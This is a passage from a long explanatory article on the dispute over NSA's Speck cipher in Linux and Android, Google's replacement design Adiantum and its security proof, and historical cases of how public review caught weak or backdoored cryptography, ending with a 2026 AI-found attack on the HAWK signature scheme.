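The fastest option was MEM, which came from Neves's own research. It turns a fixed scrambling function, such as the one inside ChaCha, into a block cipher, and its security proof assumes that the function has no detectable structure. ChaCha's function does not meet this assumption, because an input with a certain repeating pattern produces an output with the same kind of pattern. The ChaCha stream cipher avoids the problem by always including a constant in the input to break the pattern, but one step of MEM leaves no room for the constant.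 Biggers and Crowley thought the result might be secure but did not want to put it in phones.

Biggers wrote that LEA, a South Korean cipher, "may be the most viable alternative" to Speck. LEA with a 128-bit key ran only 2% slower than Speck with a 256-bit key, and he said Google preferred 256 bits but would accept 128. He still preferred Speck because cryptanalysts had studied it much more and its code was simpler and easier to maintain. LEA's designers had also published no test vectors, the worked examples programmers use to check their code, so he was not completely sure he had programmed LEA correctly.

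By Biggers's own measurements, Google could have encrypted the same phones almost as fast using a cipher with no connection to the NSA. This weakens the claim that removing Speck meant removing encryption.

### What seventy papers could prove

Biggers argued that the controversy had made Speck safer to use, because suspicion had attracted cryptanalysts. He counted more than 70 papers on the cipher, far more than on most others, and said the full versions had withstood cryptanalysis. Donenfeld was still worried because many of the design decisions had never been justified. He wanted a cipher with "acceptance of the academic community" and a large literature that both explained and analysed its design. He noted that some of the best academic cryptographers had reservations about Speck.

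Biggers answered that this complaint was out of date, since the designers had published their notes in 2017. He thought many competing ciphers came with less explanation. He also thought some papers had confused people by reporting attacks only on the smallest versions of Speck, presumably because the larger ones were harder to attack.

Ashur had written some of that research, and he disputed both points. He called the idea that the notes justified the design "an optical illusion" and repeated the criticisms he had made at ISO. He said his group had attacked the small versions because its computers could handle only those. He was "quite convinced" that on more powerful machines the group's program would find patterns in Speck128 well beyond 19 rounds, the best then known. He explained that academics usually move on once they have shown that a method works, because extending it to a larger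 version brings little scientific credit.

If Ashur was right about how academics work, the 70 papers are weaker evidence that Speck128/256 is secure than their number suggests. Many of the researchers may have stopped once the work was no longer scientifically interesting, well before they had tried every attack they could. But he was making a forecast, and he admitted that his attacks worked for only a small class of keys.

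Ashur also gave an example of how hard such forecasts are. He said that one of the NSA representatives at ISO had bet the cryptographer Tanja Lange that nobody would extend any attack on Simon or Speck by three or more rounds in the following year, and had lost the bet.

Ashur put the security margin of Speck128/256 at 14.7%, which is what the designers' allowances add up to. In August a commenter on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, objected that a margin of about 15% appeared in none of the primary sources, and that rotational attacks on Speck were no better than differential ones. The first objection is correct, because NSA never stated the figure and critics had to calculate it, but that doesn't show the calculation is wrong.

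The two sides also disagreed about how much the ISO vote mattered. Biggers pointed out that ChaCha20, which everyone in the discussion respected, was not an ISO standard either, and that Linux already included ciphers supported only by a paper from their designer. Donenfeld agreed that Linux could disagree with ISO, but said it would need a "pretty large bucket of justifications". Ashur objected to the idea that ISO's experts were bureaucrats who knew little about cryptography. Those experts included Daniel Bernstein, who had designed ChaCha20 and whose papers Biggers had praised in the same discussion.

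### Would another designer have made a difference?

In his first reply to Donenfeld, Biggers wrote that "you'd probably have a different opinion" of Speck if its designers had published the same cipher while working somewhere other than the NSA. He asked whether Donenfeld also meant to remove SM4, a Chinese government cipher that Linux had just added, or found only the NSA's designs unacceptable.

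Donenfeld denied having such a bias and said he accepted SHA-2, which the NSA also designed. SHA-2 is a family of hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint, and much of the internet relies on it. He did not say what should happen to SM4.

SHA-2 is good evidence that Donenfeld did not reject everything from NSA. It is weaker evidence of how people would receive a new NSA cipher in 2018, because the US government published SHA-2 in 2001, twelve years before the Snowden leaks, and cryptographers had studied it for a long time by 2018. Ashur gave a more recent example when he said that other NSA staff were successfully promoting at least two projects at ISO at the same time as Simon and Speck. He did not name the projects, so it's unclear how similar they were to the two ciphers.

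Ashur answered the question about SM4 by saying he would have left it out of Linux too, because he saw at least as many reasons to distrust the Chinese government as to distrust NSA. But he thought SM4 seemed more secure than Speck, and its supporters at ISO had been cooperative. "Whatever question you have about this algorithm, I can get you an answer", he wrote. That gave him more confidence in the cipher, but he did not think it was enough to trust it.

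If Ashur described the two teams fairly, NSA's name was not the only reason for Speck's poor reception, and NSA could have had a better one by behaving as SM4's supporters did. But Biggers's suspicion was also reasonable. Donenfeld's first deletion patch described Speck as "NSA-designed" before it gave any other reason, and critics asked some questions that few people would ask a university team, such as whether it was hiding better attacks than the published ones.

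Ashur ended his message by offering help with a replacement, and said that Bernstein, Orr Dunkelman and Vincent Rijmen, a co-designer of AES, had told him they were willing to work on one. Nobody replied in that thread. Four days later Ts'o submitted the file-encryption change for Linux 4.18, so neither the ISO vote nor Ashur's message had yet changed Google's plan.

### Why Android refused Speck

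Biggers explained the withdrawal in the discussion of Donenfeld's second patch (Donenfeld 2018, *crypto: remove speck*). He stood by what he and Crowley had said about Speck's technical merits, but wrote that Google could not offer the cipher because "enough people didn't *want* Speck", even though the phones in question had no encryption at all. He expected people to speculate that Google had found a backdoor, but said that Google still knew of no backdoor and of no weakness that would matter in practice.

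He had a reason to defend his earlier judgement, so his explanation alone isn't conclusive. But the other explanations fit the dates less well. The ISO vote was on the public record before Google extended Speck to file encryption, so it cannot have been the reason by itself. No one in the August discussion mentioned a new attack, though a serious flaw would have been an easy answer to Walton, who wanted to keep the code.

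Speed is a more plausible rival explanation, but it does not account for why Google gave up Speck before it had a replacement ready. Biggers had complained in April that people were asking for nearly 100 megabytes per second, well above what Speck could deliver. HPolyC was expected to be faster, which made the decision to drop Speck easier to accept. However, HPolyC was still only a proposal at that point, and Biggers warned that it was not ready to go into the kernel. If Google had wanted only a faster cipher, it could have shipped Speck first and changed later, which was the plan Biggers had described in May. Instead, Google left the phones unencrypted until the replacement was ready.

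Ts'o called the whole dispute, over both using Speck and deleting it, "purely political". This is accurate if it means that nobody had shown Speck to be breakable, but it leaves out too much of what the objectors said. Neves complained about block sizes and untested alternatives, and those complaints would have been the same for any designer. Donenfeld and Ashur objected that they couldn't check the reasons for the design, which is a complaint about missing evidence. NSA's history made that complaint more serious, and it is hard to separate the technical part from the political part.

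Biggers's explanation is the best supported for Android, partly because he claimed less. He wrote that too many people did not want Speck, without saying they all had the same reason. Phoronix's *The Controversial Speck Encryption Code Will Indeed Be Dropped From The Linux Kernel* attributed the change to fears of an NSA backdoor, which were probably part of the reason. But Biggers did not say who the people were, and neither he nor Kaiser named who at Google had made the decision. The most influential opponents may have been phone manufacturers, colleagues or the public, and the three cryptographers who argued on the mailing lists may have had little influence on the decision.

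### Why the kernel deleted the code

Donenfeld's two patches to remove Speck, both sent after the ISO vote, suggest that the kernel's developers cared most about whether anyone was using the cipher. In April he gave Speck's designer and its rejection by ISO as his reasons, and the maintainers refused. By August, Speck had lost its only known user. He then wrote that the code was unused and that the Google engineers who had written it for Linux had changed their minds, and the maintainers agreed to remove it.

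Biesheuvel gave the same explanation. He accepted that people might have political reasons for not wanting to use Speck, but said he had approved deleting the code because its contributor, who was also its main intended user and in effect its maintainer, had said publicly that he no longer planned to use it. Someone has to keep even unused code working whenever the rest of the kernel changes.

Walton was the only participant in the August discussion who argued for keeping Speck. He wrote that Android's decision had already dealt with the political concerns and that other users should still have a choice. He thought that American aerospace and car companies, among others, might need a cipher like Speck to satisfy their regulators, and that good, tested code in the kernel would save them from making mistakes in writing their own. He also worried that if Speck could be removed for political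 reasons, the Chinese algorithms SM3 and SM4 might be next.

Biggers replied that Walton had misunderstood the purpose of the kernel's cryptographic code, which is to let the kernel itself encrypt data. Speck was there only because disk and file encryption happen inside the kernel. An ordinary program that wanted Speck could use Walton's own Crypto++ library or copy the short example in NSA's original paper. The kernel's developers had also recently removed Skein, a hash function, because nobody was using it.

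But Biggers admitted that there was "a bit of a double standard", because Linux probably contained other ciphers that nobody used and nobody was trying to delete. In the final commit message, *crypto: speck - remove Speck*, Donenfeld described the code as "undesired" as well as unused. The maintainers accepted the second patch after refusing the first because Speck had no users. People's dislike of Speck explains why Donenfeld sent that patch within an hour of Google's announcement, while other unused ciphers stayed in Linux.

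## Had Adiantum been reviewed more than Speck when it was adopted?

Adiantum had received far less outside review than Speck when Linux adopted it. Researchers had written more than 70 papers on Speck and its sister cipher in five years. Google had published Adiantum only three and a half months before Biggers posted the version that went into Linux, and the paper describing the design cites no outside analysis of it. But a journal had accepted the paper by then, and the paper contains a proof that, within stated limits, anyone who broke Adiantum would also have broken AES or ChaCha. A few experts can check such a proof in a reasonable time, whereas a primitive like Speck needs years of public attempts to break it.

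### From private draft to Linux 5.0

On 24 April 2018, Biggers told Donenfeld that Google had considered Crowley's new construction but would have had to promote it with "zero or very little outside crypto review". Two days later, Crowley wrote that he had a description of the design and a proof, but that Google had not yet written any code for it. He still thought Speck was a good choice.

| Date | Event |
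|---|---|
| 3 August 2018 | A public archive receives the first version of the paper, which describes HPolyC |
| 6 August | Biggers posts code for HPolyC and asks for independent review |
| 1 September | A journal receives the paper |
| 15 October | Biggers posts new code in which Adiantum replaces HPolyC |
| 1 November | The journal accepts the paper |
| 17 November | Biggers posts the final version of the code |
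| 13 December | The journal publishes the paper |
| 7 February 2019 | Google announces Adiantum |
| 3 March 2019 | Linux 5.0 comes out with Adiantum in it |
| March 2019 | The designers present Adiantum at the Fast Software Encryption conference |

Adiantum passed peer review before it was merged into Linux. *IACR Transactions on Symmetric Cryptology*, a journal of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, accepted the Adiantum paper 16 days before Biggers (2018) posted the final patches. The developers' patch tracker lists the Adiantum patch as accepted and names Herbert Xu, who maintains the kernel's cryptographic code, as responsible for it. Linux takes in new features mainly in the two weeks after each release. Version 4.20 came out on 23 December 2018, so the code reached the main version of Linux after the journal had published the paper. LWN reported the merge on 16 January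 2019 and described Adiantum as a replacement for Speck.

Linux did not require this order, and Google chose the delay. Biggers had pointed out in April that the kernel already contained ciphers supported only by a paper from their designer. When he posted HPolyC in August, he recommended that nobody merge it or use it in products yet, because the paper was only days old and "humans can make mistakes even in proofs".

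Crowley and Biggers thank the journal's reviewers and the cryptographer Yu Long Chen for suggesting a different proof technique, which led to "a much simpler proof". A simpler proof is easier for later readers to check. The journal does not publish its reviewers' reports, so outsiders can't tell how carefully the reviewers checked each step.

HPolyC had been public since August, but the final design, Adiantum, first appeared in the Linux patches on 15 October, about a month before their final version. The two designs differ only in the hash function, and the same general proof covers both.

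### What outsiders said on the mailing lists

Donenfeld, Neves and Ashur, who had all criticized Speck, received the August patches. Donenfeld called HPolyC "a nice and interesting outcome of the whole thing" and said he looked forward to reading analyses of it as they came out. Neves commented on ChaCha's security margin. Ashur did not reply in that discussion.

Nobody replied to the patch that contained HPolyC itself. The technical comments were about the ChaCha and Poly1305 code that it needed. Biesheuvel, for example, objected to adding a file of machine-generated Poly1305 code that would be hard to read, and raised questions about its licence. Those concerns no longer applied in October, because Adiantum ran fast enough without the file.

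The November discussion was similar. Biggers thanked Biesheuvel for reviewing the previous version. Martin Willi, who had written the kernel's original ChaCha20 code, wrote "Nice work" and approved seven of the fifteen patches, but said he had done "a quick review only". The Adiantum patch was not among the seven. Much of the remaining discussion was about how the ChaCha code should fit with Zinc, a cryptography library that Donenfeld was proposing for the kernel.

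These reviewers were checking software, so their approval is weak evidence that the design was secure. The evidence that outsiders had checked the proof before the merge comes from the journal. Speck's critics did not object to Adiantum in these discussions, even though hardly anyone had studied it. This supports their claim that they cared about more than the number of papers on a cipher, although some may not have had time to read the new design.

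On 6 August Biggers wrote that Google's engineers had put no backdoor or other weakness into HPolyC, and that to the best of their knowledge the proof was correct. Outsiders could not verify this assurance, or the one NSA gave about Speck nine days later. But Biggers added, "You don't have to trust us", because anyone could check the proof independently.

### How Adiantum encrypts a sector

Adiantum had to let a phone use a fast stream cipher without storing a nonce, so it calculates the nonce from the data.

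It treats a whole 4,096-byte sector as one unit and splits it into a left part of 4,080 bytes and a right part of 16 bytes, the size of one AES block. It also uses a tweak, a value such as the sector's position, which need not be secret and makes identical sectors encrypt differently. Crowley and Biggers define encryption in four steps:

1. Hash the tweak and the left part using a secret key, and add the 16-byte result to the right part.
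2. Encrypt the right part with AES-256.
3. Use the result as the nonce for XChaCha12, a form of ChaCha12 that accepts longer nonces, and XOR the keystream with the left part.
4. Hash the tweak and the new left part, and subtract the result from the right part.

In symbols, *L* and *R* are the two parts, *T* is the tweak, *H* is the hash, *E* is AES and *S* is the keystream. Addition and subtraction discard anything beyond 128 bits:

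*M* = *R* + *H*(*T*, *L*)

*N* = *E*(*M*)

*L*′ = *L* ⊕ *S*(*N*)

*R*′ = *N* − *H*(*T*, *L*′)

The phone stores *L*′ and *R*′, which together are as long as the original sector. The nonce *N* takes up no extra space because the last step hides it in *R*′. To decrypt, the phone hashes *L*′ and adds the result to *R*′ to recover *N*. It can then regenerate the keystream and undo the other steps.

Suppose the phone overwrites Y with N in the same sector, as in the earlier example of nonce reuse. With Adiantum, changing the letter changes the hash, so AES receives a different input and produces a different nonce. The keystreams then differ, so they don't cancel when a thief combines the two stored versions. If the phone writes the same data to the same place twice, the stored result is the same, and a thief can learn only that the data matched.

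With Adiantum, changing any bit of a sector changes the whole encrypted sector, so it hides more than XTS, which reveals which blocks have changed. Biggers also used Adiantum to encrypt file names, because the existing method revealed when two names began with the same characters.

The second hash makes the scheme as strong in decryption as in encryption. The AES step is needed because, without it, an attacker who can request both encryptions and decryptions could distinguish the remaining three-step scheme from a random one, as Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff showed in 1988. AES is slow on these phones, but one call per sector takes little time, whereas AES in XTS mode needs at least 256.

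Most of these ideas came from earlier designs. HCTR (2005) and HCH (2008) hash the data, encrypt it and hash it again in much the same way, but they use AES for the bulk encryption. Adiantum uses ChaCha instead, along with hash functions that run fast on cheap processors.

### Faster than Speck

In April, Crowley had hoped, based on published benchmarks, that the design would need a little over 7.1 processor cycles per byte. The first working version, HPolyC, needed 13.6. Most of those cycles went to ChaCha12, which takes 7.1 cycles per byte on this processor, and to running Poly1305 over the data twice, at 2.9 cycles per byte each time.

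Adiantum speeds up hashing by first using a simpler function called NH to shrink each 1,024 bytes to 32, then applying Poly1305 to the result. NH takes only 1.3 cycles per byte. The figures below are for the same Cortex-A7 and sector size as the earlier table of speeds.

| Cipher | Cycles per byte | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adiantum (12 rounds of ChaCha) | 10.6 | 112 |
| HPolyC (12 rounds) | 13.6 | 88 |
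| Adiantum with 20 rounds | 14.7 | 81 |
| Speck128/256 in XTS mode | 15.8 | 75 |
| HPolyC with 20 rounds | 17.8 | 67 |
| AES-256 in XTS mode (encryption) | 48.9 | 24 |
| AES-256 in XTS mode (decryption) | 58.6 | 20 |

Adiantum decrypts over five times faster than AES-256 in XTS mode, so the wait for an app that reads 100 megabytes falls from five seconds to about 0.9 seconds. On a phone, decryption speed matters more than encryption speed because the user has to wait for data to load, while the phone can usually write data in the background.

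Adiantum's lead over Speck is smaller with the older 512-byte sectors, because the time taken by its AES call is spread over fewer bytes. At that sector size, Adiantum takes 15.8 cycles per byte and Speck takes 16.9.

### What the proof says

In the proof, an attacker is given a box that contains either Adiantum with a random secret key or an ideal cipher, which scrambles each sector at random. The attacker can use the box to encrypt or decrypt any data, with any tweak, and must then guess which cipher is inside. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "Adiantum" when the box contains Adiantum and how often they guess it when the box contains the ideal cipher. It is 0 if they can't tell the two apart and 1 if they always can.

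This is a strict test because someone who could recover the key or read encrypted data would easily win the game. A proof that nobody can win it therefore rules out those attacks too.

For an attacker who makes *q* requests, Crowley and Biggers prove that the advantage is at most

(ε + 2 × 2⁻¹²⁸) × *q*(*q* − 1)/2 + (best advantage against XChaCha12) + (best advantage against AES-256)

The last two terms measure how well an attacker with similar resources could distinguish each primitive from its ideal version. If both primitives are strong, these terms are tiny and the first term matters most.

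The first term covers the chance that two different requests give AES the same input or ChaCha the same nonce, which would undermine Adiantum's security. The hash function makes this unlikely because, for any two different inputs, the chance that their hashes differ by any given amount is at most ε, a very small number. Mathematicians have proved this property for Poly1305 and NH without assuming that any cipher is secure.

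With *q* requests there are *q*(*q* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so the limit on the attacker's advantage grows with the square of the amount of data. Cryptographers call this a quadratic bound. Encrypting ten times as much data under one key makes the limit about a hundred times larger.

For 4,096-byte sectors and 32-byte tweaks, the first term is about *q*²/2¹⁰¹. Suppose an attacker gets a phone to encrypt 512 gibibytes (2²⁷ sectors) under one key. Their advantage is then at most 2⁵⁴/2¹⁰¹, or 2⁻⁴⁷, about one in 140 trillion. Encrypting that much data would take the Cortex-A7 about 80 minutes. The designers recommend encrypting no more than 2⁵⁵ bytes (about 36 petabytes) with one key. At that amount, the limit on the attacker's advantage is 2⁻¹⁵, or one in 32,768, but the phone would need 11 years of continuous encryption to reach it.

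The proof assumes that nobody encrypts the secret keys themselves as data, so the software has to prevent that. It also does not cover programming mistakes, or keys that leak through the time a calculation takes. The designers chose hash functions and a stream cipher that run in constant time when implemented in the natural way, but they accepted less thorough protection for the single AES call because constant-time AES software is hard to write. Adiantum also does not detect tampering.

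### What people still have to trust

Biggers told the kernel's developers that one need not "trust" Adiantum, only XChaCha12 and AES-256. This is correct if Adiantum's security proof has no mistakes and the software follows the design. The proof and its definitions are about seven pages long, and a specialist can read them and determine whether the proof is sound. If it is, it holds against every attack covered by its security definition, including ones that nobody has thought of.

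Nothing similar was possible with Speck itself. Reviewers could test it only against attacks they knew or could invent, so NSA's refusal to say what attacks it knew mattered a great deal. NSA might also know of better attacks on AES or ChaCha, but this worried people less because the agency had not designed those ciphers and both were already widely used.

Crowley knew from experience how hard it is to design a new primitive. In 2000 he presented Mercy, a disk cipher he had built from scratch, and the cryptanalyst Scott Fluhrer published an attack on it soon afterwards. For Adiantum, he used other people's ciphers instead.

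The Adiantum paper cites 13 works of cryptanalysis on ChaCha and its predecessor Salsa20, one of them by Crowley. The list may be incomplete, but it is much shorter than the literature on Speck, so the number of papers doesn't fully explain why ChaCha was easier to accept. ChaCha's advantages were its larger security margin, its acceptance among academic cryptographers, and ten years without anyone extending the best attack by even one round. AES had a much longer record than either cipher, though Biggers noted that its 256-bit version had a smaller security margin than ChaCha12.

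### Twelve rounds instead of twenty

The most contested choice was to use ChaCha with 12 rounds instead of the usual 20. Donenfeld wrote that introducing the shorter version felt like "a bit of a step backwards", even if it was probably secure enough. He asked which phones had been too slow with 20 rounds and whether such phones would be around for long.

Crowley answered that users and manufacturers would resist any encryption that made phones noticeably slower, so Google would always choose the fastest option with a solid security margin. He said the designer of Salsa20 had chosen 20 rounds when cryptographers knew less about this kind of cipher. The best attack worked on 7 rounds and needed about 2²⁴⁸ steps. He asked Donenfeld why 20 was the right number, and whether 24 would be better.

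Donenfeld replied that he was less worried about security than about departing from a widely accepted norm and complicating the code. He again asked for measurements from real phones, which he assumed Google had.

Neves corrected Crowley's figure, writing that researchers had reduced the 7-round attack to about 2²³⁵ steps but that every attack so far seemed to "hit a wall at 8 rounds". He considered the margin at 12 rounds reasonable and "still somewhat better than that of the AES". Ten years of work had cut the number of steps by a factor of about 8,000 without extending the attack to another round. This was useful support, because Neves had criticized the Speck plan and had no reason to favour Google's new design.

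The existing research on ChaCha applies equally to the 20-round and 12-round versions, so using fewer rounds lowered the security margin but did not create a new, unstudied cipher. Biggers acknowledged the lower margin when he added the 12-round version to Linux.

Google could have avoided the dispute by accepting a lower speed. Adiantum with the more cautious 20-round ChaCha runs at about 81 megabytes per second on the Cortex-A7, which is faster than Speck128/256, and Speck had been fast enough. But only the 12-round version reached the nearly 100 megabytes per second that people had been asking for. The choice of 12 rounds is defensible, but Google made it because of commercial pressure for speed, and it left users with a smaller security margin.

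### Adoption and later analysis

When Crowley and Biggers announced Adiantum in February 2019, they called it "very new" but said they could have high confidence in it because of the proof. Manufacturers could turn it on for phones that launched with Android 9 and fell below Google's existing speed cut-off for AES. Phones above the cut-off still had to use AES. Crowley and Biggers also said Google intended to require encryption on all new Android devices.

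Google ended the encryption exemption for new slow phones with Android 10, released in September 2019, and made Adiantum the permitted alternative to AES. This was about a year and a half after the first Speck patches.

The developers of NetBSD, a free operating system separate from Linux, also added Adiantum to their disk encryption, and it was part of NetBSD 10 in 2024. This is modest evidence of confidence in Adiantum outside Google, because NetBSD's developers did not sell cheap Android phones and could have kept using AES.

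In 2021 Crowley, Biggers and Nathan Huckleberry, also at Google, published HCTR2, a related design for processors that do have AES instructions. Linux added it in 2022, and the US standards agency NIST has since proposed basing a new family of standard encryption modes on it. HCTR2 revises HCTR, one of the designs that had inspired Adiantum. While working on HCTR2, the three found a mistake in HCTR's specification and another in a 2008 security proof by Debrup Chakraborty and Mridul Nandi. Together the mistakes invalidated the security level the proof claimed. Adiantum has its own proof and was not affected. But the 2008 proof had appeared at the same conference series where Crowley and Biggers presented Adiantum, and no one published a correction for 13 years.

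## How well has public review caught weak ciphers?

Speck's critics and Adiantum's designers both held that nobody should rely on a cipher until outsiders have had a fair chance to break it. This rule is not foolproof, as the 13-year-old mistake in HCTR's proof shows. Six other designs give a better idea of when outside review works, how long it takes and what can stop it from mattering. They are famous cases, chosen because they differ from one another. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses reviewers have missed or how many secret ciphers are sound.

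| Design | Purpose | What outsiders could see | Weakness became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | General encryption | Cipher from 1975, but not the reasons for its design | 1970s (short key) |
| GEA-1 | Mobile data on early phones | Nothing officially | 2021 |
| TEA1 | Police and industrial radio | Nothing officially | 2023 |
| Dual EC | Generating random numbers | Full design from 2004 | 2006 and 2007 |
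| SIKE | Agreeing on secret keys | Core method from 2011 | 2022 |
| HAWK | Digital signatures | Full design from 2022 | 2026 |

### Ciphers that nobody outside could read

TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, ambulance services, railways and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in the 1990s and kept its ciphers secret, so manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see them. Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from a radio and published their findings in 2023. One of the ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits before using it. An eavesdropper has to try about four billion keys instead of about a trillion trillion, which ordinary computers can do in minutes.

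GEA-1, also a secret ETSI design, protected data on early mobile networks from the late 1990s. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained a copy from an unnamed source, and in 2021 they showed that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security. They could not reproduce the weakness in similar ciphers with randomly chosen parts, and concluded that the designers had put it there on purpose. Phone makers were supposed to stop including GEA-1 in 2013, but the researchers found it in phones from 2017 and 2018.

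ETSI attributed the weakness of both ciphers to the export rules of the time, which restricted strong encryption, and rejected the word "backdoor" for TEA1. People who bought the equipment thought they were getting 80 or 64 bits of security, and they could not find out otherwise for more than twenty years because the designs were secret. Once specialists had the designs, they found the weaknesses in far less time.

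A secret cipher isn't necessarily weak, however. Midnight Blue also studied TEA2, the TETRA cipher reserved for European emergency services, and reported no comparable weakness. Because both ciphers were secret, buyers had no way to tell that TEA1 was weaker than TEA2.

These two cases are only a partial guide to Speck. They support publishing a cipher, and NSA published Speck in full. The dispute at ISO was about NSA's own analysis of the cipher, which NSA withheld.

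### The warnings about Dual EC

Dual EC is the case that Speck's critics had in mind. It is also the closest to Speck, because NSA supplied a public design and promoted it as a standard. Dual EC is a generator of random-looking numbers, not a cipher. Software uses these numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can usually break the encryption that depends on them.

Most of the history below comes from *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), which draws on documents released under US freedom of information law. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange also criticized Speck, but the paper quotes the documents at length, so readers can judge for themselves.

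| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | The full design appears in a draft US industry standard |
| October 2004 | A NIST cryptographer asks where one of its constants came from |
| 2005 | ISO publishes a standard that includes Dual EC |
| March and May 2006 | Academics show that its output is not random enough |
| June 2006 | NIST makes it a US government standard |
| August 2007 | Two Microsoft researchers show that it could contain a backdoor |
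| September 2013 | Newspapers report on the Snowden documents, and NIST advises against using it |
| April 2014 | NIST drops it from the draft of its revised standard |

In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was biased, with some patterns appearing more often than they should. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his result and called the generator insecure. NIST standardized it in June without fixing the bias. Producing fewer bits at each step would have removed most of the bias and closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet described in public.

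The backdoor depends on two constants, P and Q. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that connects them, and could then use it to predict everything the generator produces after seeing one output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, because nobody could tell from the design alone whether anyone had kept the number. In November, Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

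NIST told Schneier it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, and it left the standard unchanged. Only the people who had generated the constants could supply such evidence, so critics had no way to produce it. The documents show that NSA had told the standards committee it generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". Opponents of Speck faced a milder version of the same problem at ISO.

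In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified memos among the Snowden documents appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC and pushed the standard on ISO, a task it privately called "a challenge in finesse". Cryptographers learned little new about the mathematics from the documents, but the documents changed people's view of NSA's intentions. NIST (2014) says that it advised against the algorithm immediately after the news reports. It then removed Dual EC on the basis of its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". A NIST bulletin by Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version of the revised standard.

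Academic cryptographers had considered Dual EC discredited since 2007. In 2013 it turned out to be in dozens of commercial products and to be the default generator in a widely used software library from RSA Security. In December of that year, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The public warnings were correct and came from well-known experts, but they had little effect on people who bought software without knowing which generator it used.

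The review was also less public than the dates suggest. ISO and the US industry body ANSI charge for their standards, which discourages outsiders from reading them. NIST allowed six and a half weeks for comments on its draft, and none of the published documents named NSA as the source of the design. Don Johnson, who presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop in 2004, said that it offered "increased assurance" in exchange for being slow. When the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked about the constant that October, Johnson told him that there was a safer way to choose it, but that NSA had rejected the idea and told Johnson not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

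Other insiders saw the danger before the public did. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the backdoor by January 2005 and applied for patents on using it and on preventing it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by several researchers who investigated the affair, the main application was public from July 2006, one month after NIST adopted the standard. It attracted no general attention until Lange described it in a talk in December 2013. In March 2007, NIST changed Dual EC in a way that made the backdoor easier to use, and Project Bullrun dates the discovery of that change to January 2014. Publication alone was not enough, because somebody with the right expertise also had to read the documents and tell the product's users.

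Speck's critics did better than Dual EC's, mainly because they reached the adopters in time. National bodies could vote at ISO, and Google could cancel its plan on its own before any phone depended on Speck. But the technical comparison is weak, because Speck has nothing like the two unexplained constants in Dual EC that could hide a secret.

### NSA's secret improved DES

Unexplained choices by NSA can also make a cipher stronger, as they did with the older Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed DES with advice from NSA, and the US government published it for comment in 1975 and adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles data using eight lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM and NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

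In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the method behind the strongest attacks on Speck so far. DES resisted it surprisingly well, but usually became much easier to break when they altered its tables even slightly. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that his team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its choice secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

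A secret attack therefore stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. That precedent made it reasonable for ISO experts in Berlin to ask NSA which attacks it knew when it published Speck. But in the case of DES, the secret knowledge protected users, and someone who had refused to use the cipher because of its unexplained tables would have been mistaken about them.

Critics could evaluate the DES key length for themselves, and they were right that 56 bits was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. According to NSA's declassified internal history, the agency helped strengthen the tables but wanted a 48-bit key, and 56 bits was a compromise with IBM. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST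 withdrew the standard in 2005.

The designers' secret knowledge was also incomplete. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which worked better against DES than the differential attack did. The tables gave less protection against this method, which suggests that the designers had not prepared for it. A complete design rationale from 1975 would have told outsiders a great deal, but it would not have covered every later attack.

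### Two public designs that fell quickly

None of the last three designs had a fair test, because the designers or standards bodies withheld something. SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was developed more openly. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the public-key cryptography now in use. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the core method in 2011. A large team developed it into a candidate for NIST's new post-quantum standards, and specialists studied it for years.

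On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in its competition for another round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that researchers in this area had not thought to apply. Other mathematicians soon extended the attack, and SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and should not be used.

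SIKE revealed extra information that similar methods did not. Christophe Petit gave some warning about this in 2017, when he showed that such information was enough to break some unusual variants. His attack did not affect SIKE itself, and the results of eleven years of review were mostly reassuring until 2022.

Still, reviewers found the flaw before SIKE became a standard. Google and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had tried SIKE on some real web connections in 2019. They combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. This precaution added little overhead and did not require anyone to guess which method would fail.

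HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had a similar experience in 2026. Software uses digital signatures to prove who sent a message, and HAWK was another candidate in NIST's post-quantum process. Its designers published it in 2022. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The Hacker News (2026) put the model's work at about 60 hours and gave these estimates of the cost of an attack:

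| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (small test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

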